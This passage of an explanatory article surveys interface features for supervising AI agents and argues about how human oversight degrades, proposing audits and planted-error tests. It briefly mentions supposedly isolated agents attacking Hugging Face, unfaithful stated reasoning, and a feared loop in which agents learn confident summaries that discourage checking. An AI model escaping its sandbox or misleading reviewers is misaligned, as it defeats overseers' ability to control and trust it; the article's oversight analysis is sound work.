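| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step trace, during the run or afterwards | The stated reasoning may not be faithful, and the level of detail is hard to get right |
| Transfer of control | A way to pause the agent or take over | Some actions may already be under way |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive pages, such as banking, where the agent also captures less information | People can watch without paying attention |
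| Custom rules | A say in what the agent may do and when it must ask | Rules may be ambiguous, or may switch off safeguards |
| Editable memory | A way to see, correct and delete what the agent remembers | Developers may bury the controls in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | Confirmation that the agent is working in an isolated environment, and signs of whether the isolation is holding | A poor measure could make a broken sandbox look safe |

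Many of these features make a product easier to use, so developers have a reason to include them even without a rule. Feng and colleagues still want rules for them, because a company might remove a feature for convenience or after a test showed that customers preferred the product without it. But they advise regulators to start with the features that developers have the least commercial reason to include. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning, but few show the condition of its sandbox, such as the sandbox's age or whether any activity has leaked out. The attack on Hugging Face by supposedly isolated agents suggests that this information is useful.

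Companies already have a reason to provide a pleasant trace and a reassuring summary, since both tend to make people trust the product. They have much less reason to disclose an assumption, as in "All 50 children live in the state. You did not say so", or to list failed attempts and requirements that nobody has verified. A law about readable records would do the most good by requiring those parts first.

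Feng and colleagues studied what existing interfaces contain, so their work doesn't show whether any of the six patterns prevents harm. They recommend testing the effects on users, and having government institutes and independent evaluators check that a required feature works as it should. An inspector could easily check an unsubscribe button by pressing it and seeing whether the emails stop. Checking a trace would be much harder, because the inspector would have to find out whether the agent did anything that the trace left out.

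### When people stop checking

A required record could even do harm by creating an illusion of accountability. A company might point to its log and to the employee who approved the action, although nobody could realistically have understood the log or supervised the action.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make this likely. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to people who use agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goal while following a fast stream of technical detail and judging each request as an expert would, and many take shortcuts. In one study, experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do and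 assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop, which they present as a risk, not something they have observed. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired person's careless click counts as much as a considered decision. Agents could then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make people check even less.

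Some of their evidence is indirect, including programmers' accounts of their own boredom, older research on automation, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it measures how well someone can audit an agent after supervising one for a year. Still, the approval experiments with Claude Code suggest the same conclusion, and redesigned traces have so far helped people find errors faster but not find more of them.

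Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the reply that richer audit logs and better explanations would solve the problem. But they argue that people need attention and judgment to use an explanation, and that prolonged use of AI may weaken both. Explanations can also be wrong or increase misplaced trust. No screen design can make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

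This is a serious objection to any rule that relies on the user's constant attention. Two of the six design patterns, the live trace and watch mode, rely on it. Feng and colleagues concede the problem with watch mode, which they compare to making drivers keep their hands on the wheel of a car that steers itself. The objection is weaker against the other patterns. A stop button or an editable memory is useful even if people seldom think about it, and software can monitor a sandbox all day.

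The objection also applies less to audits after the run. A rested auditor who wasn't there during the run can check a few important actions instead of approving hundreds. Mitchell and colleagues include audits among the measures that still work when the original supervisor's judgment has declined, and suggest checking an agent's summary of its work against the raw log. But an audit comes too late to stop an irreversible action, so it can't replace approval of large payments or deletions.

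Their other proposals would make a record more useful. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would show an auditor whether they had thought about the case. Reviewers should not benefit from an approval or have a target for the number of cases they complete. Organizations could give reviewers breaks, move them between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI so that they remember what a good result looks like.

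Organizations could also plant known errors and count how many their reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to rate their staff, and that people may learn to score well without becoming better reviewers. But a regulator would need only a team's total. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. If they catch only 10, the organization needs to change the record, the workload or the reviewers' training before it can claim that people are overseeing its agents.
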